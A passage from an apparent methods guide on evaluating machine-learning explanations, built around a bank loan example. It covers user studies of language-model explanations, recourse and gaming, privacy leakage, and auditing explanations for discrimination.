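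The comparison also doesn't isolate what explanations add. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* provided explanations and feedback, and its participants did better than either the model or people alone. They did just as well with feedback and the model's confidence, without explanations. Feedback may therefore be necessary for people to benefit from some explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

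Loan officers get poor feedback in their normal work, because defaults take months or years to appear and the bank never sees how refused applicants would have done. The bank could train them on old loans with known outcomes and show them the result after each decision. To find out whether explanations help, it should train some officers with explanations and others without, then test everyone on new cases.

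### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, so its explanations could be especially persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on two kinds of task, with very different results.

The first task was a set of visual puzzles in which people had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. In an initial experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Each person received explanations from a language model for some puzzles and heatmaps for others. These are the combined results:

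| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence, so an evaluator who measured nothing else would have concluded that the explanation was the useful part.

In a second experiment, separate groups of 20 people got different kinds of help with similar puzzles. The models were wrong on 4 of the 10 puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer in 16.2% of these cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability of each possible answer. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and no kind of help led to significantly higher overall accuracy than the model's answer alone.

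The other task used LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right 60% of the time. Each group again had 20 people:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
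| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people follow right answers and correct wrong ones. The group that saw them was significantly more accurate than every other group, and was the only one more accurate than the model. This is clear evidence that fluent explanations can do more than increase agreement. Even so, these participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

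The contrast fits the idea that an explanation has to be easy to check. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text. Someone reading about a visual puzzle has to match the words to shapes and positions, which takes more work. But the two tasks also involved different language models and different participants, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure how hard the explanations were to check. With 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, the results need replication.

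Unlike an LSAT question, a loan file does not contain the answer, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. If the bank gives its officers written reasons, its test should include cases in which reasons generated by a language model support a recommendation that turned out to be wrong. Officers who see those reasons should reject at least as many of these recommendations as officers who see only the score.

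## Checking what happens when people act on an explanation

A refused applicant may spend a year acting on the bank's letter. The sixth step is to find out what people do with an explanation and how this affects them, other applicants and the bank. Much of the harm appears months later and where the bank can't see it, so the evaluator has to decide in advance what to look for.

### Seven causes of harm

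Martens and colleagues list seven characteristics of explanations that can lead to harm. Most of these examples are adapted from theirs:

| Root cause | Example in a loan letter | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The letter cites job stability, which the model does not use | The applicant turns down a better job for nothing |
| Irrelevant | The letter lists every input, though most did not affect this decision | She works on the wrong one |
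| Unstable | Two SHAP calculations for the same file give different top reasons | She asks again and gets conflicting advice |
| Incoherent | A customer with no technical training receives SHAP values | She misreads them or gives up |
| Revealing | The letter discloses the bank's income threshold or another borrower's details | Competitors, fraudsters or neighbours learn something they should not |
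| Unnecessary | The letter lists 100 inputs when €200 more income would be enough | She misses the easy solution |
| Cherry-picked | The letter leaves out a reason that would embarrass the bank | Nobody contests that reason |

The list is based on argument and invented examples, so it does not show how common each problem is. It works best as a set of prompts for the evaluator, who asks of each cause who might act on the letter and who would be harmed as a result. Earlier steps should already have caught most unfaithful, unstable and incoherent explanations, and the next section covers providers that choose reasons to suit themselves.

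Unnecessary explanations also waste money. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a card company explains all 100 million of its daily transactions, including the ones it did not flag, at $0.01 each. That costs $1 million a day for explanations that customers do not want.

### Advice that fails when someone follows it

Even a faithful and clear counterfactual can be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few inputs:

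- **Each change corresponds to an action.** People cannot simply raise their income. They can change jobs, work more hours or wait for a raise, and each of these affects other inputs too.
- **The training data show how large a change is.** To find the smallest change, a program has to compare money with years. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equal to a year in a job, and another's might make it $10,000. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost this applicant.
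- **The decision has nothing to do with the rest of a person's life.** An applicant who stays in her job to improve her score may give up a post with better health insurance.
- **The model is stable and monotonic, and its only outputs are yes and no.** An earlier section covered stability and monotonicity. Loans also have interest rates, and an applicant may reach the target only to be offered a rate she would never accept.

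The bank in our example would approve the applicant at an income of €48,000 if nothing else changed. Suppose she stays in her job and her pay rises by €2,000 a year. After four years she earns €39,000, and her longer credit history and time in the job have helped lower her score to 28. She qualifies while earning €9,000 less than the letter's target. A new job at €48,000 would not get her the loan, because it would reset her time in the job.

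To give better advice, the bank would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her autonomy. An explanation card, described earlier, is an easier improvement because it can state what she must not change.

### How often the listed reasons cannot help

US lenders often choose the reasons in a refusal notice by ranking the inputs with SHAP or LIME. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether changing any of the listed inputs would lead to approval. They also propose a different ranking, based on a **responsiveness score**:

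responsiveness of an input = reachable values that lead to approval / all reachable values

A program takes one input and lists the values the person could change it to. It leaves out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and adjusts any other inputs that must change as a result. It then runs the model on each case. In the paper's example, a model rejects a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. Going down to two loans or none leads to approval, but going down to one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor leads to approval, so that input scores 1, while age scores 0.

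These are the results for logistic regression, a model based on a weighted sum, on three public datasets. Each SHAP or LIME list contained four inputs:

| | Home equity credit (HELOC) | German credit | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants refused | 56.1% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| **Of those refused:** | | | |
| No possible change leads to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Changing one input is enough | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
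| Approval requires changing two or more | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| SHAP list has no input that helps by itself | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |
| LIME list has no input that helps by itself | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

Out of 1,000 home equity applicants, the model therefore refuses 561, and about 125 of those could do nothing to change the result.

SHAP and LIME caused only some of these failures. In the home equity data, 59% of refused applicants had no single input that would help, so no list of separate reasons could have worked for them. Among the other 41%, the SHAP list included a helpful input for about 55% of people and the LIME list for about 18%. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change helped somewhat, but 70.3% of the SHAP lists for home equity still contained nothing useful.

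The real situation is probably worse, because the researchers excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone. Knowing which input to change may not be enough either. In a version of the third dataset with exact values, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. A different model, XGBoost, would have approved her if she had been using 66%, but not if she had been using 55%. For another applicant, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a decrease.

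One weakness of responsiveness scores is that they depend on which values count as reachable. Our applicant could reduce her debts in steps of €1,000 to anything from €13,000 to zero, and 9 of these 14 values lead to approval, so debts score 0.64. If the provider assumes that her income can rise to at most €60,000, income scores 0.45. If it assumes a limit of €100,000, income scores 0.77, which is higher than debts, although her real prospects are the same. The evaluator should therefore ask how the provider chose the limits.

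Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who cannot change the result and notifying developers or regulators. The notification is sensible, but people who cannot change the result may have the most reason to contest it. The bank should give them its reasons and tell them that nothing they can change would currently lead to approval.

People can also lose out by acting on an explanation that exaggerates the benefit. Suppose an explanation leads a driver to expect that a tracking device will cut her insurance premium by €200. She pays €120 for the device, but her premium falls by only €80, so she loses €40. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, prove that a simplified picture of a model can be safe for people whatever their costs only if it never overstates the gain. SHAP and LIME do not guarantee this. Recommending an action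 and giving its exact predicted result avoids the problem, provided that people either follow the recommendation or change nothing. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants responded to information about feature importance in ways that did not serve them best.

### Why successful advice can increase errors

Advice that works for each applicant may still make the bank's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this can happen because counterfactuals usually recommend the smallest sufficient change, which takes people just past the cut-off, where the model is least certain about them.

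Suppose a model approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, the cut-off that produces the fewest errors. It refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance, so about 10 of the refusals are wrong. All 100 then make the smallest change that leads to approval.

- If their real chance of repaying rises to 50%, about 50 of the 100 approvals are wrong.
- If only their records change, their chance is still 10% and about 90 approvals are wrong.

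In Fokkema and colleagues' example, with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.31 if people truly improve and to 0.5 if they do not. On real income and home equity data, errors increased for most combinations of model and counterfactual method, but one model's error rate on the income data, for example, fell from 0.15 to 0.05. The researchers had to simulate whether people would repay after the change, because no dataset records that.

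They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial, but the error rate is a poor measure of harm here. If people really improve, 50 of the 100 get loans they can repay, whereas none got a loan before the advice. A bank would also not choose a 50% cut-off. At the earlier amounts (€1,000 earned on a repaid loan, €5,000 lost on a default), it should require at least an 83% chance of repayment, where gains and losses cancel out. If all 100 people really reach that level, errors rise from 10 to about 17, but the bank breaks even and 83 people get loans they can repay. If only their records change, the bank loses €440,000. The evaluator should therefore find out whether the recommended change lowers the actual risk of default.

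The bank can also respond by moving the cut-off. Suppose every applicant can lower their score by up to 4 points. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 30 to 26, it approves the same people as before, but applicants scoring between 26 and 30 now have to make a change first. Fewer of these borrowers default if the change reduces their real risk, but if it doesn't affect that risk, the advice has only created work for them.

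Advice that changes an applicant's data without improving their qualifications can stop working once the model is retrained. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives the example of a company that selects software engineers for interviews. A relevant degree makes someone a better engineer, whereas activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is only a sign of skill, and people can generate it automatically. If many applicants do so, the next model will learn to ignore it. In a simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance after retraining fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed standard counterfactuals, but did not fall for people who had followed advice aimed at their actual qualification. The size of the drop is specific to the simulation, which made the superficial change easier. To give advice that improves qualifications, a provider also has to know what causes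 the outcome, and banks often don't.

### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means improving a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The best-documented case involves a poverty score in Colombia. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed households and calculated a score from 0 to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people and found that, from 1998 on, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it. General household surveys, where nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such difference.

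Officials, rather than families, seem to have been mainly responsible for the pattern. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on the same day, and all of them had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians traded eligibility for votes. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly 3 million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

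This is strong evidence that publishing a formula can be expensive when the people who enter the data gain from the result. It is weaker evidence about refusal letters, because applicants learn much less from a letter and a bank can check their documents. The government kept the next formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulated the new system.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, explain when a known rule encourages real effort instead. In their classroom example, a grade combines a test and homework. Studying improves both, while cheating improves only the test and copying improves only the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. If the test makes up a share w of the grade, the gains per hour are:

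- studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- cheating: 3w
- copying: 3(1 − w)

Studying raises a student's grade the most when w is between one third and two thirds, so the teacher can announce a 50:50 split and students will study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, half an hour of each would add 2.5 points to both scores, more than an hour of studying would. No weights could then make studying the best choice, and the teacher would have to make cheating harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that keeping a rule secret is not a robust defence, because people learn about it by watching its decisions, and insiders learn more than outsiders.

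For a lender, this means preferring inputs that are easier to improve honestly than to fake. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) predicts that people close to the cut-off are the most likely to choose easy manipulation. For these people, advice on the smallest change needed for approval also looks easiest to follow.

Other theoretical work finds that secrecy does not always protect the decision-maker. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, find that under some conditions a firm gains from openness and its predictions may even improve, although users do not always benefit. According to Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, hiding a model can make decisions worse when people base their behaviour on earlier versions. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*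 (2026) shows that full disclosure is not always best for the system either. These results depend on assumptions about what people know and how much effort or money each change takes, so a bank has to measure the effects in its own case.

Two field experiments are more encouraging than the Colombian case. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built decision rules that account for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. In a large experiment in Kenya, these rules did better than standard ones. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages telling them they could view their credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose. Paying on time is a real improvement, but the messages were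 about a score, not the reasons for a decision.

### What explanations give away

An explanation can disclose information about people in the training data. The risk is clearest for example-based explanations. If the bank describes five earlier borrowers in detail, someone who knows one of them may recognise the record and learn that this person defaulted. Martens and colleagues note that counterfactuals combined with outside information can also help identify a person, and that explanations may reveal whether a particular person's data were used in training. Repeated requests increase the risk because each answer can add a detail.

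Explanations can also reveal the model itself. Our bank's weighted sum has only five numbers, so anyone with a handful of exact scores for different records could work them out. Copying a complex model takes many more answers. Barocas and colleagues point out that the most helpful remedies for bad advice, such as several alternative counterfactuals or a tool for trying out changes, also reveal the most about the model.

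The bank can reduce these risks and still give applicants the reasons for their own refusal. It can show averages over large groups instead of real borrowers, limit how many hypothetical records one person may test, and give auditors fuller access under a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether these risks justify explaining less

The case for giving less detailed explanations is strongest in fraud detection, where fraudsters would gain the most from the detail. Martens and colleagues describe a card company whose explanations mention round amounts, so fraudsters learn to avoid such amounts. If the company blocks a customer's card by mistake, the customer still needs a way to contest the decision, for instance through an employee who can see the reasons.

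The case against giving explanations is weaker for loans. Barocas and colleagues distinguish two grounds for giving reasons: people can use them to get a better result, and people deserve to know why someone decided against them. Evidence that recourse fails undermines only the first. As an alternative, Fokkema and colleagues themselves suggest explanations that help people contest decisions. An applicant who points out a wrong debt figure in her file makes the bank's decision more accurate without having to change anything about her life.

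A bank that fears gaming should first check the data that applicants and staff can alter, and consider dropping inputs that anyone can fake. If it still wants to withhold a detail, it should show how disclosing that detail would cause harm, and withhold nothing else. These risks justify limits on bulk access and on advice that does not work, but not refusing to tell a person the reasons for a decision about them.

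### Indicators to collect

The hardest thing to measure is whether people lowered their real risk or only improved their score. The bank has to see who repays, because honest applicants who follow the letter can also increase the number of applications just below the cut-off. Suppose 200 people get loans after following the bank's advice, and the model predicts that 10% of them, or 20, will default. More than 28 defaults would rarely happen by chance. If 40 default, the advice has probably improved people's records more than their finances. The bank should also compare this group with borrowers who had similar scores without any advice, in case the model is inaccurate near the cut-off.

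| Risk | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Reasons that cannot help | Share of letters in which no listed input could change the decision by itself, and share of refusals that nothing could change |
| Failed recourse | Share of people who made the recommended change, applied again and got approval |
| Harmful side effects | Money, time and opportunities that people gave up to follow the advice, from interviews after 6 and 12 months |
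| More errors among all applicants | Defaults among people approved after advice, compared with predictions and with similar borrowers who had none |
| Gaming | Share of changed entries that documents confirm, and unusual clusters of identical records by branch or employee |
| Disclosure of personal data | Number of sample explanations from which an independent tester can identify another borrower |
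| Disclosure of the model | How accurately an independent tester can predict the bank's decisions from the explanations one customer could collect |
| Unnecessary explanations | Cost per explanation, and share of recipients who open it or use it |

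## Checking whether an explanation exposes or hides unfair treatment

Regulators, consumer groups and lawyers may use an explanation to judge whether a bank treats people fairly, and the bank may use the same explanation to persuade them that it does. If an explanation is supposed to help people hold the bank to account, the evaluator needs a seventh step, which is to test whether readers can detect unfair treatment from the explanation and whether it reassures people who have good reason to object.

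### What one honest letter cannot show

Suppose two banks use the scoring model from our example. The first refuses everyone who scores 30 or more. The second refuses women at the same score but refuses men only if they score 35 or more. Our applicant scores 38, so both banks refuse her. Both can send her a letter with the same attribution, because her score is the same, and the same counterfactual, because debts of €8,500 would have brought her score below 30. Every number in the letter is correct, but she cannot discover from it that the second bank lends to men who score 33 and refuses women with identical finances.

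The applicant lacks information about other people. *Social bias blind spots* points out that discriminatory intent is rarely visible, so people have to infer discrimination from circumstantial evidence, such as how few members of a group succeed. A single letter contains no such evidence, so it can expose unfair treatment only if the cause shows up in her own case, for instance if an attribution lists her gender. Even then, she cannot tell how many other people it affected.

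An accurate reason may also be unfair. If local employers underpay women, a bank's rejection letter that gives low income as the reason correctly describes the model, but the bank may still be wrong to rely on income in this way.

### Testing detection and reassurance together

One experiment can test both. The evaluator prepares a fair model and a discriminatory one, and gives each participant a refusal from one of them. Some participants receive only the refusal, and others also receive a letter. These are invented results for the share of people who think the bank treated them unfairly:

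| What people receive | Fair model | Discriminatory model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 40% | 40% | People are guessing |
| Refusal and letter A | 20% | 20% | The letter reassures people whether or not they have reason to object |
| Refusal and letter B | 60% | 60% | The letter makes people suspicious of any model |
| Refusal and letter C | 20% | 60% | The letter helps people tell the models apart |

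If the evaluator tested only the discriminatory model, letters B and C would look equally good. By the earlier formula, about 80 people per cell would be enough to detect a difference between 20% and 40%. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) outlines a related test for credit, in which 400 people would take part in a simulation that refuses an applicant only because she is a woman.

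Participants should also say what they think was unfair and whether they would complain. Someone who suspects the postcode when the model used gender has not detected the problem. Asking people whether they understood is not enough. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), job seekers and human resources staff used a tool for assessing fairness. Their self-rated understanding of the tool correlated only weakly with their performance (0.26), and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51).

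### Whether people notice unfair treatment

People object when the stated reason for a decision is openly discriminatory. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged a hiring decision as less fair when the explanation was discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when they received no explanation. But the researchers note that real decision-makers would avoid such an explanation because it could lead to prosecution.

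An early experiment by Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared several styles of explanation. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), the experiment found that explanations based on particular cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped readers notice unfair differences between cases. It also found that descriptions of how each feature influenced decisions made readers more confident that they understood the model and more likely to consider it fair.

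Goyal and colleagues then tested whether it matters how the model discriminates. A model can use a protected trait, such as gender, directly or through a **proxy**, an input correlated with the trait. The researchers took real loans from the lending site Prosper, gave each borrower an invented gender, and made the women more likely to repay late. One model used gender. Another instead used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

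The 350 participants each judged ten borrowers and saw the model's prediction for each one. The model expected three of the five men and two of the five women to repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The table lists the changes associated with seeing the chart:

| Measure | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the system is fair to both genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | No significant change |
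| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points | No significant change |
| Women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men whom participants expected to repay on time | No significant change | No significant change |

The charts helped people notice direct use of gender but not use of the proxy. In both cases, they also made people's own decisions less fair to women, even when people noticed the bias.

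Participants' comments suggest why. Some who saw the chart turned the model's bias into a respectable-sounding reason, writing that a borrower from a women's college had not attended a good college. Another participant, who already knew about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The charts also raised accuracy, by about 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But the researchers had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data, so following the bias counted as accurate. A bank that measured only accuracy would have judged the charts a success.

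Before participants judged ten more borrowers, the researchers told them that the model had predicted that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants with the university model also learned which universities were women's colleges. Among those who also saw the charts, agreement that the system was fair fell by 0.66, and the share of women they expected to repay rose by 10 percentage points. Without the charts, the same information made people more aware of the unfairness but did not significantly change how equally they treated men and women.

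People who had both the charts and the extra information treated men and women no more equally than people who had neither, so the information roughly cancelled the harm from the charts. Everyone also learned about the bias before the second round, so the study can't show how much their decisions would have changed with practice alone. For accountability, people who see a proxy in an explanation need to be told what it stands for.

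Showing a protected trait can also mislead people. In Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl's *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people inferred others' occupations from short biographies with a model's help. The explanations affected how fair people thought the model was, which was related to how often they followed it. But the explanations did not help them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. According to Goyal and colleagues, people who thought the model less fair overruled it more, even where this made the outcome less fair.

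Explanations may continue to make decisions less fair even after people lose access to the model. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) that found this effect in bidding for rented housing.

An explanation method that passes a faithfulness test may still fail to reveal unfair treatment. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined models that detect hate speech and found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method was and how well it identified racial bias. Some versions of the methods scored better on faithfulness than others but were significantly worse at identifying bias.

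### Accurate information that reassures people

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that an explanation can make people less critical without containing anything false. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that increases trust without helping anyone judge the model.

One model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It used only race and sex, although the data also included grades and class rank. Because most candidates passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so on 20,000 candidates the discriminatory model would have made about 220 more mistakes.

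The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three groups, and each person judged whether eight candidates would pass.

- The **Baseline** group (28 people) saw basic facts about the model's origin, the candidate's profile and the model's prediction.
- The **Model** group (27 people) also saw figures on the model's accuracy.
- The **Everything** group (28 people) saw all of this, charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

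All the information was correct, but the researchers chose it to mislead. They left out the importance scores, which would have shown that only race and gender mattered. They gave the model's accuracy without saying that passing everyone would have been more accurate. For the similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model failed every Black man.

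| Measure | Everything | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups combined) |
| Overreliance | 89.3% of errors | 75.3% of errors (other two groups combined) |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (Baseline) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two groups combined) |

The Model group's trust score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either other group's. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group mentioned problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups with more information. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

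The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. Of four ratings, only the one for fairness across races differed significantly between groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Baseline group rated the model 3.9, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. The study was small, the model was an extreme case, and there was no fair model for comparison. The study shows that a provider can create unjustified trust by choosing which true facts to present. It does not show that explanations in general hide discrimination, because an honest list of importance scores would have exposed this model.

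The example-based letter in our loan case has a similar weakness. The applicant reads that three of the five borrowers most similar to her did not repay. This describes what those borrowers did, but not whom the model would approve, so a discriminatory bank could send her the same letter.

To check an explanation for trust junk, an evaluator can ask whether each item in it would look different if the model were unfair. The size of the dataset, the name of the university that built the model and a chart of the applicant's income would all look the same, so they are not evidence of fairness, though they may have other uses.

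### When the provider chooses the explanation

Explanation methods often rank the inputs differently for the same output, which researchers call the **disagreement problem**. The provider can therefore choose which explanation to give, as the following invented example shows.

A bank's risk score adds 1.5 points for every €1,000 of debt and 1 point for every percentage point of the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. It subtracts 0.5 for every €1,000 of income. An applicant owes €14,000, earns €31,000 and lives in a neighbourhood where 12% of borrowers default. Her refusal letter lists the two largest contributions:

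| Compared with | Debts | Neighbourhood | Income | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (€8,000, 6%, €39,000) | +9 | +6 | +4 | Debts and neighbourhood |
| Applicants who only just qualified (€9,000, 9%, €40,000) | +7.5 | +3 | +4.5 | Debts and income |

Both letters are correct, but a regulator would notice the use of neighbourhoods only from the one that compares her with the average applicant. A counterfactual about her debts would also be correct without mentioning the neighbourhood. The bank could defend the less revealing comparison by citing Shanklin and colleagues, who favour comparing refused applicants with people who only just qualified. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the bank chose this comparison to help applicants or to hide the use of neighbourhoods.

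Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) for the point that this ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are difficult to contest. The argument applies where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests:

1. Several explanations of the same decision are defensible.
2. The provider sees all of them and chooses one.
3. The recipient sees only that one and has no access to the model.
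4. The recipient therefore cannot conclude that the model ignored an input just because the explanation does not mention it.

An explanation cannot settle a dispute about whether a decision was fair if an interested party chose the explanation in this way. Testing it for faithfulness would not solve the problem, because faithfulness measures also give conflicting results, and the provider could choose among those too.

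The argument does not apply to an engineer looking for faults in her own model, since she has no reason to pick a flattering explanation. Providers can also be held to some explanations, even ones they chose themselves. If a bank's letter states that debts of €8,500 would lead to approval, an applicant who reduces her debts to that figure, with everything else unchanged, can hold the bank to it. But she cannot treat the letter as a complete account of the bank's reasons.

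Correll and colleagues also cite research on manipulation, in which a provider tampers with fairness scores or explanations to hide unfavourable facts about a model.

### What would make accountability work

The specification should already set the rule for selecting reasons. If it also fixes the method and the comparison group in advance, the provider has less room to choose. *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* (Goethals, Martens and Calders) describes a related approach, an algorithm that uses counterfactuals to identify bias and tries to counter the disagreement problem by reducing flexibility.

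But the bank in the example could choose the comparison that hides the neighbourhood and use it consistently for years. A regulator or another party with no stake in the result should therefore approve the choice, or require the bank to report the reasons under more than one comparison. Even an approved method may be unsound. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (2025) warns that explanation methods can inherit bias from the data or the model, and that there is no standard procedure for using them to examine fairness.

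**Outcome statistics by group.** Approval rates show how other people were treated, which a single letter does not. A common measure is the approval rate for the disadvantaged group divided by the rate for the other group. If a bank approves 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.67. US guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Such figures are reliable only with enough cases. A difference between two women out of five and three men out of five could easily be chance, whereas about 95 applicants of each gender would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 40% and 60%. The bank may also lack data on gender. Goyal and colleagues had to invent their borrowers' gender because US lenders are not allowed to consider it and the Prosper data did not include it. Without this data, an auditor might have to ask a sample of applicants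 to volunteer their gender.

A gap in approval rates does not show what caused it. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, regardless of gender. If 75% of the men and 25% of the women have high incomes, the bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women. Income explains the whole gap, but someone still has to judge whether the bank is justified in using income this way, because statistics can't settle that.

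How the bank presents the figures can also affect whether people see discrimination. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply and the bank approves half of each group. Men make up 80% of the people it approves and 80% of the people it refuses. Hsee and Li's *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* reports ten experiments in which people saw either who was accepted or who was rejected. They thought the decision-maker discriminated more against the minority when they saw who was accepted. A bank could therefore appear fairer by publishing only its refusals. It should publish the approval rate for each group instead.

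Statistics also show only the differences that someone looks for. *Social bias blind spots* argues that people seem to tolerate bias in favour of attractive people because they do not notice it.

An outside auditor who can run the model can test it directly instead of relying on the explanation the provider chose. The simplest test is to change the gender in many files, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions change. At the bank with separate cut-offs for men and women, every woman who scores at least 30 but less than 35 would get the loan if her file listed her as a man. If this happens in 40 of 500 files, the auditor has direct evidence of unequal treatment.

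The auditor can report such a result to lay readers in one sentence. In the user study for *NoMatterXAI* (2024), participants read how often a text classifier's decisions stayed the same when the researchers swapped words such as "he" and "she", then chose which of two classifiers was less biased.

Changing the gender does not reveal a proxy, however. A model that uses university instead of gender would make exactly the same decisions after the change and appear perfectly fair. The auditor therefore needs several kinds of evidence:

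| Evidence | Separate cut-offs for men and women | University as a proxy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's letter | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if the letter lists the university and the reader knows the link |
| Changing the gender in many files | Reveals it | Does not reveal it |
| Approval rates by gender | Reveal a gap, but not its cause | Reveal a gap, but not its cause |
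| Changing the university in many files | Does not reveal it | Reveals that the model uses it |

The auditor also has to check that the bank has supplied the model and cut-offs it really uses. One way is to collect letters directly from refused applicants, run their records through the supplied system and check that it produces the same scores and decisions as the letters.

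## Moving from toy data and proxy tasks to real use

Much of the evidence so far comes from small datasets, planted mistakes and volunteers who judged loans for strangers. The eighth step is to work out how far such results apply where people will use the explanation, and to run further tests if the original conditions differ too much from real use. A **toy problem** is a small or artificial dataset or task that researchers choose for convenience rather than for its likeness to real use. A **proxy task** is an easier task that replaces the one the explanation is meant to support, such as predicting a model's output instead of deciding on a loan.

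### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do:

| Level | What happens | Loan example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | A computer scores the explanations, without people | Checking that each counterfactual leads to approval | The method is new, a study with people would be unethical, or earlier studies have shown that the score matters to people |
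| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the model would approve an invented applicant | The question is general, such as which format people understand fastest |
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task or part of it | Loan officers decide past applications in their usual software | Someone claims that the explanation helps with this task |

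Their rule is that the test should match the claim. For tests of the real task, they also recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help. If a note from an experienced colleague doesn't improve officers' decisions, a computed explanation probably won't either.

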